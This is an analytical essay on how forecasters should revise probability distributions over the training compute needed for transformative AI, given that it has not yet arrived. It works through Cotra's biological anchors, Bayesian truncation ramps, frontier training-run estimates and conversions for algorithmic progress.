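# Updating estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI on the fact that it does not yet exist

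## Compute requirements for transformative AI and why forecasts must be updated

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It does not exist yet. Some researchers forecast its arrival by estimating how much computation is needed to train it and when a developer will first have that much. Nobody knows the amount needed to within a factor of a billion, so forecasters express it as a probability distribution.

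Such a distribution goes out of date as developers run larger training jobs. Each time one finishes without producing transformative AI, low estimates of the compute requirement become less plausible. The largest runs took about 10^23 operations in 2020 and now take about 10^27, so a forecaster who still uses an unchanged distribution from 2020 is assigning probability to amounts that developers have already tried. The forecaster has to reassign that probability, and the forecast for next year depends on how they do it.

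### Training compute

Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) describes training as a massive amount of trial and error. To train a neural network to tell dogs from cats, a developer feeds it a million labelled photographs. After each one, the training program adjusts the network's internal settings to make the right answer a little more likely next time. Every adjustment takes arithmetic, and bigger networks and harder tasks require more of it.

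*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of computational operations used in training. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Training totals are so large that forecasters work in powers of ten and call each factor of ten an order of magnitude.

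The compute needed for a given result falls as algorithms improve. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), by Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI, cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved roughly every nine months, a fall of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. If the same pace held for transformative AI, a requirement of 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms would shrink to about 6 × 10^30 with 2026 algorithms. A compute requirement is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster states which year's algorithms it assumes.

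Most forecasters hold the compute requirement fixed at its base-year level and count algorithmic progress as growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base year. At the pace just given, a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 2026 would count as about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP in 2023 terms. A forecaster who also lowers the requirement to reflect this progress counts it twice.

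Training requires data and people as well as compute, so a forecast based on compute needs some justification. Barnett argues that compute should usually run short before data does. A developer who uses compute efficiently enlarges the network and its training data at about the same rate, and training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires only ten times the data. Karnofsky is more guarded about what compute can achieve. A developer must also hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the system a huge number of tries at the task that matters, and any of these may turn out to be prohibitively difficult. This affects the update too, because if enough compute does not guarantee success, failure at a given level of compute is weaker evidence that the level is too low.

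### From a requirement to a date

A compute-requirement distribution is a probability distribution over the minimum training compute needed to produce transformative AI with a given year's algorithms. It gives the probability that any particular amount of compute would be enough. Forecasters combine it with a projection of the compute developers will have each year to estimate when transformative AI will arrive.

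Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* (2023) does this by simulation. Each run draws a requirement T from the distribution and a possible future for three other quantities: a developer's spending on one training run, the FLOP bought per dollar, and the multiplier for better algorithms. Spending times FLOP per dollar gives physical FLOP. For 2023, the starting figures were $61 million and about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or roughly 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Multiplying by the algorithmic gain gives effective FLOP, and transformative AI arrives in a run in the first year that effective FLOP exceeds T. The probability of arrival by a given year is the share of runs in which it has arrived by then. With the default settings, this was 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch AI presented these figures as the output of extrapolated trends, not as its authors' considered view.

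If the growth of effective compute were certain, the probability that transformative AI arrives by a given year would equal the probability that it requires less than that year's effective compute, and no simulation would be necessary.

### The biological anchors report

The best-known distribution of this kind comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra defines transformative AI somewhat more specifically than usual, as software that makes economic growth about ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. The report estimates the compute needed to train a single model whose copies, in wide use, would have that effect. No existing system offered a direct measurement, so Cotra used reference points from biology to form six competing hypotheses and assigned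 the remaining probability to all of them being too low.

| Hypothesis | What fixes the requirement | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^27 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
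| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback after weeks to years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | not estimated | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's. The medians are the rounded figures in Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report, except in the lifetime row, where the median is the brain's total lifetime computation multiplied by Cotra's factor of 1,000.

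The lifetime and evolution figures come from short multiplications. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds performs 10^24 in all. For evolution, Cotra multiplied 10^16 seconds of animal history by 10^25 FLOP per second across all the nervous systems alive at once. The genome and horizon hypotheses use a longer formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra's central estimate for F was 10^16, ten times the estimate for the human brain. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, and K·P^α is the number of training examples a network of that size needs. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Cotra thought anything from one second to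 several years was plausible for H, and called it the biggest source of uncertainty for the horizon hypotheses, since the compute requirement grows in proportion to H.

Mixing the hypotheses by weight gave a distribution that spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, as Cotra told the interviewer Daniel Filan in 2021. The brain's lifetime compute is only ten times the roughly 10^23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft and whose training run was the most compute-intensive of 2019. Even after Cotra moved the lifetime hypothesis up by three orders of magnitude, it still gave substantial probability to requirements below AlphaStar's compute, and more to requirements that a company could have met for between $30 million and $1 billion. Several companies had the money and a strong motive to spend it, but transformative AI did not exist. Cotra therefore removed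 the probability below AlphaStar's compute and reduced it for some range above.

The particular numbers are tentative. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the 2020 post that announced the report, Cotra warned that the estimates were "very much in flux". David Roodman, who reviewed an early draft, objected to averaging the hypotheses' distributions. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* (2022) reproduces his argument that the hypotheses are all attempts to measure one number, and that the Bayesian way to combine uncertain measurements of one number is to multiply their distributions and rescale, not to average them. Commenters on that post replied that the hypotheses are rival accounts of what the first transformative system will look like, so at most one can be right. This seems correct. Multiplying a bell curve centred on 10^27 by an equally wide one centred on 10^41 gives a curve that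 peaks at 10^34, an amount that neither account singles out. Averaging leaves probability on both accounts until evidence favours one of them, as the absence of transformative AI does.

### Bayes' rule for non-arrival

Write x for the base-ten logarithm of the requirement, so that x = 27 stands for 10^27 FLOP. Bayes' rule for the observation that transformative AI has not arrived is

new density at x = old density at x × L(x) ÷ Z

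The likelihood L(x) is the probability of seeing no transformative AI by now if the true requirement is 10^x. Z is the average of L over the old distribution. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities sum to one. Z is also the probability that the forecaster should have assigned beforehand to seeing no transformative AI by now.

A forecaster might start by assigning a 20% probability to each of the five orders of magnitude between 10^25 and 10^30 FLOP in which the compute requirement could fall. Developers then train systems with up to 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, and none is transformative. If the forecaster is sure that a sufficient run would have succeeded, then L, the probability of this outcome given the requirement, is 0 for the lowest order of magnitude and 1 for the other four. Z, the overall probability of the outcome, is 80%, so the probability of each of the remaining four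 rises from 20% to 20 ÷ 80, or 25%.

A less confident forecaster might think that, even if 10^26 FLOP were enough, there was a 50% chance that transformative AI would not have appeared yet, because developers had trained on the wrong tasks or had not yet put the system to wide use. L for the lowest level is then one half, and Z is 90%. The probability of the lowest level drops to about 11%, and each of the others rises to about 22%. Forecasters disagree almost entirely about L at levels that developers have already reached. Karnofsky's worry about missing ingredients supports a higher L at those levels, while Cotra's view that somebody would probably have spent a billion dollars if that were enough supports a lower one.

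For a forecaster who assumes that transformative AI can come only from a large enough training run, the likelihood L of non-arrival is 1 for every compute requirement above the largest run so far. Updating therefore raises the probability of each of these requirements by the same factor and leaves their relative odds unchanged. For example, non-arrival at 10^26 FLOP is no evidence on whether a requirement of 10^28 FLOP is more likely than one of 10^35 FLOP.

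For a mixture like Cotra's, the rule also changes the weights of the hypotheses, so cutting the low end off each curve is not enough. The forecaster multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its Z, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose two hypotheses start at 50% each, and the forecaster now rules out compute levels that held 40% of the first one's probability and none of the second's. Their weights become proportional to 0.6 and 1, which is 37.5% and 62.5%.

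### Per order of magnitude, per year, and given no arrival so far

In the five-level example, 20% is a probability per order of magnitude. It concerns the requirement alone and involves no dates.

The probability per calendar year also depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it takes two years to grow tenfold, and the 20% is spread evenly across the interval, each of those years gets 10%. If it takes one year, that year gets the full 20%. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Cotra's forecast, the report and its 2023 successor implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, while later data indicated 10.7-fold. An order of magnitude takes 1.8 years at the lower rate and slightly less than one at the higher. Someone who switched to the higher rate would have to raise the yearly probability by a factor of about 1.85, even if their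 beliefs about the requirement stayed the same.

Either kind of probability can also be conditional on transformative AI not having arrived yet. Once the lowest level of compute has been ruled out, the next order of magnitude has a 25% probability, or 12.5% for each of two years. If the first of those years also passes without transformative AI, the probability for the second rises to 12.5 ÷ 87.5, or about 14.3%. This is the hazard rate, the probability of arrival in the coming year given no arrival so far, and it is usually what people want when they ask about next year. An old chart of probability by calendar year shows too low a probability for the remaining years, because it still assigns some to years that have already passed.

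In this example, non-arrival has no single implication for whether a forecaster should expect transformative AI sooner or later. The average estimate of the compute required rises from 10^27.5 to 10^28. But the frontier has meanwhile moved from 10^25 to 10^26, so the average remaining gap has shrunk from 2.5 orders of magnitude to 2.

### A running example

Five equal blocks are too crude for realistic work. A smoother distribution, useful for seeing the size of the effects, makes the logarithm of the requirement normal with mean 32 and standard deviation 3, in FLOP with 2023 algorithms:

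old density at x = exp(−(x − 32)² ÷ 18) ÷ (3√(2π))

Barnett gave this centre and spread as a personal view in a 2023 forum comment. They are an illustration, not a recommended estimate. Half the probability lies below 10^32 FLOP, about two thirds lies between 10^29 and 10^35, and 13% lies within half an order of magnitude of 10^32.

Only about 1% of the probability lies below 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run when Barnett wrote, and 4.8% lies below 10^27. Ruling out everything below 10^27 would therefore scale up the rest of the curve by only 5% (1 ÷ 0.952). If the same curve were centred on 10^30, 16% would lie below 10^27, and ruling that out would scale up the rest by 19%.

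## Measuring how much compute has been tried without success

Before removing any probability, a forecaster has to decide how much compute developers have already tried. To do this, the forecaster has to find the largest training run that is old enough for its effects to show, then convert its compute to the equivalent amount for the algorithms that the distribution assumes.

### The largest training runs

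Developers rarely publish their training compute, so most figures are outside estimates. Estimators can calculate the compute directly if a developer discloses a model's parameter count and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it was trained on. Training a standard language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If the developer discloses less, estimators multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. When even that is impossible, they may work backwards from benchmark scores, as Epoch AI did to estimate that Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

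| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | DeepMind | 2019 | about 10^23 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | about 3 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | order of 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | about 5 × 10^25 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | above 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 |

Grok-3 was the first model above 10^26 FLOP in the database behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Soon after one developer reaches a given level of compute, many others do too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that by April 2025 there were two public models above 10^26 FLOP and about 30 above 10^25.

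Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels its compute estimates "Confident" (within a factor of 3), "Likely" (within a factor of 10) or "Speculative" (within a factor of 30). A "Likely" estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would allow anything from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^27. An error of one order of magnitude either way is tolerable because the distribution over the compute required spans more than twenty orders of magnitude.

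The figure for 2026 is the least certain. Epoch AI's public summary of its findings names no run of 10^27 FLOP and still lists Grok 4 as the largest known. The summary is probably out of date, because it gives the largest AI data centre the capacity of about 700,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, while a page Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026 gives 1.5 million. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, so 1.5 million of them running at 40% of that speed for 100 days would perform about 5 × 10^27. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and seventeen months of that growth from Grok 4 also leads to about 5 × 10^27. A round estimate of 10^27 for December 2026 is therefore twice the largest documented run and a fifth of what the hardware and the trend would allow.

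Evidence from Anthropic suggests a lower figure. The company said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, used no more than 10^26 FLOP. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread. A commenter there noted that, since Anthropic said only "most", its largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Even so, the most capable models are evidently not always the ones with the most compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that Grok 4 learned from more data than any model before it, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

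### Reinforcement learning and unreleased models

Developers train a modern language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming, and the training program reinforces the behavior that led to success. Reinforcement learning used to take a trivial share of the compute, but its share is no longer trivial.

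Epoch AI does not count the second stage as a separate run. For instance, the Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training its earlier model V3, and Epoch AI counts the two as one. This rule prevents double counting, but a forecaster still has to check whether a model's compute estimate covers both stages, because a total that covers only pretraining understates how much compute the developer tried.

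The omission can be serious. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text but had capability scores of 127 and 149, and it attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. These look like scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The top score on that index has risen about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so the 22-point gap would equal about a year and a half of progress at the frontier.

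Epoch AI also leaves out any model that its developer has never revealed, and it learns of the others only when they are announced or released, some time after training ends. It thinks the largest models of any period are likely to become public eventually, but its data has gaps in the meantime. For example, the data OpenAI published on its models in November 2026 included an unreleased internal model. These gaps matter less for updating on non-arrival, because a model that has only just finished training, and that nobody outside the company has used, has not yet had a chance to transform anything.

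### What counts as non-arrival in December 2026

As of December 2026, AI has proved famous mathematical conjectures and writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Many people in 2020 would have expected a system with those abilities to be transformative. Whether it counts as transformative depends on the definition, and the forecaster has to use the definition that the compute distribution was built for.

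Cotra defines transformative AI by its effect on economic growth, so proving a famous conjecture does not count. An economy that doubles every 25 years grows by about 2.8% a year, and one that doubles every two and a half years grows by about 32%. World output in 2026 is still growing at roughly 3%, so no AI system has had the effect that Cotra described.

However, the definition concerns what a model's copies *would* do in wide use, while growth statistics cover only what they have done so far, so a sufficient model could already exist without showing up in the statistics. Training takes several months, and the developer then tests the model before releasing it. Customers must then buy access, connect the model to their systems and reorganise work around it, and some industries first need new equipment or a change in the law. Statistical agencies take further time to publish their figures.

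The delay matters because compute grows quickly. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* put the recent growth of effective compute at 10.7-fold a year. At that pace, if a model's economic effects take a year to become visible, the newest model whose effects could appear in economic growth figures has about a tenth of the effective compute of the latest one, or about a hundredth if the delay is two years. A forecaster who counts today's largest training run as a failure because economic growth is still 3% therefore rules out one or two orders of magnitude too many.

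Some forecasters use a lower bar, which is AI that can do the work of AI researchers. They reason that such a system could improve its successors, so the larger transformation would follow. This bar is quicker to test, because a laboratory can put a new model to work on its own research within days, without having to persuade customers to use it. Software that could speed up the whole economy tenfold could presumably also do AI research, which is highly paid and done almost entirely on computers. A model that clearly fails the lower bar therefore fails Cotra's too, and forecasters can update without waiting for the growth figures.

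AI had not cleared the lower bar by December 2026 either, although it was closer. AI could write most of the code without doing most of the research, because people still choose many of the experiments, interpret them and decide which results to build on. If programming took half of a researcher's time and AI did it instantly, output would at most double, because the other half would take as long as before.

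Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of that remaining work AI has taken over. The evaluation group METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. The research test gives results sooner than the economic test, but it depends on what the laboratories disclose rather than on public evidence. As AI takes over more of the research, it will also no longer clearly fail the research test, and forecasters will have to rely on the slower economic test.

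The two definitions also need separate distributions. If AI can automate its own development with less compute than it needs to transform the economy, the distribution for automating AI development should be further to the left. Finding that some level of compute is enough for AI to automate its own development does not rule out that the same level is enough to transform the economy.

### Converting compute to the distribution's base year

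To find out which part of a 2020 distribution a 2026 run has tested, the forecaster converts the run's compute to effective compute in 2020 terms:

compute in base-year terms = compute used × g^n

Here g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, and n is the number of years since the base year. If g is 3, a run of 10^27 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to 27 times as much compute in 2023 terms, or about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. In 2020 terms, it is equivalent to 729 times as much, or about 7 × 10^29 FLOP. Without the conversion, almost three orders of magnitude of the 2020 distribution would look untried.

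The answer is very sensitive to g. Cotra assumed in 2020 that the compute requirement would halve only about every three years for some of the anchors. At that rate it halves twice in six years, and the same run is equivalent to only 4 × 10^27 in 2020 terms.

| Assumed algorithmic progress | Yearly gain | 10^27 FLOP in 2023 terms | In 2020 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 3 years | 1.26 | 2 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 |
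| Halving every 16 months | 1.68 | 4.8 × 10^27 | 2.3 × 10^28 |
| Halving every 9 months | 2.52 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 2.6 × 10^29 |
| Threefold gain a year | 3 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 7.3 × 10^29 |

The highest and lowest figures in the last column differ by a factor of about 180. No plausible error in the estimated size of a training run is nearly that large, so a forecaster with a 2020 distribution should focus on g before trying to determine whether the latest run used 5 × 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP.

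The forecaster must use the same value for past and future algorithmic progress. Faster progress shortens a forecast by bringing high compute requirements within reach sooner, but it also means that developers have already tried more of the distribution without success. Someone who updates Cotra's model with a threefold gain for the years ahead, but measures past failures with the old three-year halving time, counts only the first effect.

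The formula also assumes that the largest run used the best algorithms of its year, which Grok 4 and Claude make doubtful. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a Claude model trained on 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to 2.7 × 10^27 in 2023 terms. Grok 4, with two years of algorithmic progress, is equivalent to at most 4.5 × 10^27. Both are well below the 2.7 × 10^28 obtained by multiplying a round 10^27 by the full 2026 gain. That higher figure is right only if somebody trained a model at the largest scale with the best methods, and the model should count as a failure only once there has been time to see what it can do.

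### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Cotra's slow rate came mostly from one study of image recognition, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They rebuilt six of the leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the best of 2012. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, and across the six the compute required halved about every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress towards transformative AI, because researchers can tune their methods directly to a benchmark but not to a transformative task that no model has yet performed. Such a task might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra said this part of the forecast had received the least research.

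Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress turned out to be the part of Bio Anchors that was furthest off. Her rate amounted to a gain of about 30% a year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200%, a factor of 3.0, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The retrospective's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings. Measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy tasks and hard ones such as frontier AI.

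An experiment by Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, gives a smaller figure. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published language model recipe and a public text dataset, then trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total of about 44, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, 10^27 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 4 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020. The experiment covers only public methods and pretraining, so it misses companies' secret methods and their gains from reinforcement learning.

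The newest evidence is OpenAI's record of its models' pretraining loss, which its chief scientist, Pachocki, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki argues that most of what AI systems can do comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is the thing to track. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code.

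Two days later METR, where Cotra now works, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

It is tempting to read this as algorithms improving seven times as fast, but loss does not convert to compute so directly. Researchers usually describe the relation with a scaling law:

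L = E + A × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is effective compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and A and b are constants. Loss therefore falls at b × (L − E) times the growth rate of C. Since L − E shrinks as models improve, for loss to fall seven times as fast, effective compute must grow by more than seven times as many orders of magnitude per year. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been growing tenfold a year before 2026, it would now have to be growing more than ten-million-fold a year.

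That is hard to believe, and it is more likely that the earlier rate was unusually low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes how little the loss changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw presents this as the leading explanation, not as established fact. If gw is right, part of the steep line reflects catching up, and it is weak evidence of how quickly algorithms will improve in 2027.

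The measurement is also open to doubt. Mowshowitz mentions that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, and that the data may not correct for this. The test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Training data that happened to resemble OpenAI's code would also lower the loss without making the model better at much else.

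Anthropic responded in December with its own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss predicts well how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. This is the largest gap for a forecaster, because judged by loss alone, OpenAI made almost no progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period that included o3 and the whole shift to reasoning models.

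To update on non-arrival, a forecaster needs the total gain since the base year and can mostly ignore the bend in the curve. A company that stalls for two years and then catches up ends with about the same total as one that improves steadily. The bend matters much more for estimating the probability of arrival next year.

### Whether one multiplier is enough

Using a single value of g assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute in every run and on every task, and neither part of that assumption holds well.

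Some improvements save more compute as training runs get larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture of experts, where only part of the network works on each token, saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. If real improvements behave like this, Patel and Han's experiment at 10^19 FLOP understates the gain at the frontier. Patel and Han also note that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text, and this would make their experiment overstate the gain.

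Davidson describes how a company could measure the gain from better algorithms at full scale. Suppose it trains a model on 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, and the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match that model. The gain is the ratio of the two, about 3.3. Davidson argues that this exaggerates how fast AI would improve if compute stopped growing, since part of the gain appears only because the run was larger. Testing the new algorithms at the old scale is better for that question. The full-scale comparison is the right one for updating on the absence of transformative AI, because the forecaster wants to know how much compute the older algorithms would have needed to match the actual run.

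Nobody can make this comparison over six years. A value of 7 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms means that a developer with 2020 methods would have needed a run two million times the size of GPT-3's to match a 2026 model. No one has tried a run that large with 2020 methods, and it might not have worked. Patel and Han think that better model designs helped mainly by preventing training from breaking down as networks and computer clusters grew, which made large amounts of compute usable at all. If 2020 methods would have failed before reaching that scale, no amount of compute would have let them match a 2026 model, and a requirement in 2020 terms has no definite meaning.

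A forecaster can reduce the problem by forming a new distribution with a recent base year. With a 2023 base year, the estimates from the slowest and fastest rates in the table differ by a factor of about 13 instead of 180. This helps only if the forecaster estimates afresh how much compute 2023 algorithms would need. Shifting Cotra's old distribution left by some multiplier brings back the same uncertainty.

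Differences between tasks are harder to deal with. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so the gain since 2023 may be very large for those tasks and modest for running a company or a hospital. The relevant value of g is for whichever task is delaying transformative AI, and nobody has measured it because nobody knows which task that is.

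Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra's model for treating algorithmic progress as a fixed number rather than a distribution. Estimates of how much compute has already been tried should also account for this uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster is considering a requirement of 10^28 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, and a developer has trained a model on 10^27 FLOP with the best 2026 methods. That run was large enough to meet the requirement if algorithms have become at least ten times more efficient since 2023, or at least 2.15 times more efficient each year. If the forecaster thinks this is 70% likely, they should assign a 70% chance that the 10^28 requirement has been tried.

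## Removing probability below the compute already used

The simplest way to update on non-arrival is truncation, the sharp cut from the five-level example. The forecaster sets the probability of every requirement below the frontier to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one.

Truncation ignores runs that developers could have afforded but never tried. If a run ten times the size of the largest so far would produce transformative AI, some company might already have paid for it. The absence of transformative AI is therefore also weak evidence against requirements somewhat above the largest run. A forecaster who accepts this can replace the sharp cutoff with a gradual one, which removes nearly all the probability just above the largest run and less and less at higher levels.

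### Cotra's ramp

The ramp that Cotra used in 2020 is four orders of magnitude long. A requirement of C FLOP keeps a share w of its original probability:

w = (log10 C − 23) ÷ 4, for C between 10^23 and 10^27

w is 0 below 10^23 operations, roughly AlphaStar's compute, and rises to 1 at 10^27, where it stays. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, so at the same price per operation, w rises from 0 to 1 between training costs of about $1 million and $10 billion.

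| Requirement, FLOP | Cost at AlphaStar's price | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | $1 million | 0 |
| 10^24 | $10 million | 0.25 |
| 10^25 | $100 million | 0.5 |
| 10^26 | $1 billion | 0.75 |
| 10^27 | $10 billion | 1 |

Since w serves as the likelihood, each row gives the probability that nobody would have built transformative AI by mid-2020 even if that much compute had been enough. In the middle row, for $100 million of compute, the probability is one half. Cotra presented the procedure as a loose approximation to a Bayesian update, and chose the endpoints and the straight line between them by judgement.

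The ramp can also be read as an average of sharp cuts spread evenly along its length, which makes it easier to calculate with. Suppose companies would by now have built anything transformative that needed less compute than some limit, but the forecaster does not know the limit. If the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10^23 and 10^27 on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it lies below a requirement of 10^25 is one half, which is the value of w there.

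### The market argument

Cotra went so far past the largest run because of the money at stake. Cotra estimated that if machine learning became transformative, the value it adds to the economy would rise from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions. Many companies could raise $100 million to pursue a share of that. If $100 million were enough to develop transformative AI and nobody had spent it, investors would have to be badly wrong about the value of AI companies and of the chips and researchers they need. That would contradict the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what people know. Cotra did not think markets were always efficient, but did expect prices to reflect an opportunity that large.

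Cotra also argued that technologies tend to improve gradually, so if transformative AI were only slightly out of reach, the models just short of it should already have had large economic effects. As of 2020, no models had had such effects. This argument works even if no company has considered a larger training run, because it depends on what existing models do rather than on what investors would pay for.

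Both arguments weaken as the requirement rises. A company might risk $10 million on a hunch, but $10 billion would be a large part of even the biggest technology company's annual budget. Models trained with four orders of magnitude less compute than a transformative model needs might also have no visible effect on the economy. Cotra saw no particularly strong market evidence against requirements above 10^27 FLOP, so the ramp ends there.

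### How quickly companies invested

The market argument assumes that companies would have noticed the opportunity, but there is some reason to doubt this. When GPT-3 came out in 2020, some observers expected Google and Facebook to start projects within months that used a hundred times as much compute, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The first known model above that level was Gemini Ultra, in December 2023, three and a half years after GPT-3.

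Spending rose quickly but steadily. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run, counting energy and hardware depreciation, grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) checks this against cloud rental prices for the same chips and gets 2.5-fold. At 2.4-fold a year, spending takes more than five years to grow a hundredfold and more than ten to grow by the four orders of magnitude in Cotra's ramp. Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates cost $490 million to train, came out nearly six years after AlphaStar.

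GPT-4 is a useful test case because it was plainly worth building. OpenAI trained it in 2022 on the order of 10^25 FLOP. With the methods of 2020, the same result would have taken between 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, if algorithms were improving as slowly as Cotra assumed, and 9 × 10^25, if they were improving threefold a year. At AlphaStar's price per FLOP, that would have cost $160 million to $900 million. Several companies could have paid this in 2020, but none did, so an extremely valuable model remained unbuilt even though the compute it required was in the middle of Cotra's ramp.

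A defender of the market argument can reply that spending rose slowly because larger runs would not have been transformative. If 10^25 FLOP had been enough, models trained on 10^24 would have been astonishing, and companies would have spent more sooner. This objection is fair, since nobody can observe how companies would have behaved if the requirement had been lower. But it explains less about GPT-4, because companies took years to pay for the next large improvement even though GPT-3 was already impressive and the improvement was worth a great deal. The share of probability kept at $100 million should probably have been well above one half.

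In 2020 this hardly affected the forecast. Cotra's ramp removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime hypothesis, about 10% from the short-horizon hypothesis, and less than 5% from each of the others. Given the weights on the hypotheses, it removed about 4% to 7% of the whole distribution. Halving the ramp's length would have left the curve nearly the same.

### Reweighting the hypotheses

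After cutting each hypothesis's curve, the forecaster must also reduce its weight in proportion to the probability it lost, then rescale the weights.

Forecasters working from charts can easily miss this step. Cotra warned that the plotting software rescaled every curve to the same total area, so the lifetime curve became taller after losing its low end and looked no less credible than before. Mixing the rescaled curves using the old weights would restore the lifetime hypothesis's missing 30%. It would put that probability at the low end of what survived, close to the frontier, where it has the largest effect on forecasts for the next few years. Forecasters can avoid this by mixing the original curves first and then applying the ramp to the combined curve, which adjusts the weights automatically.

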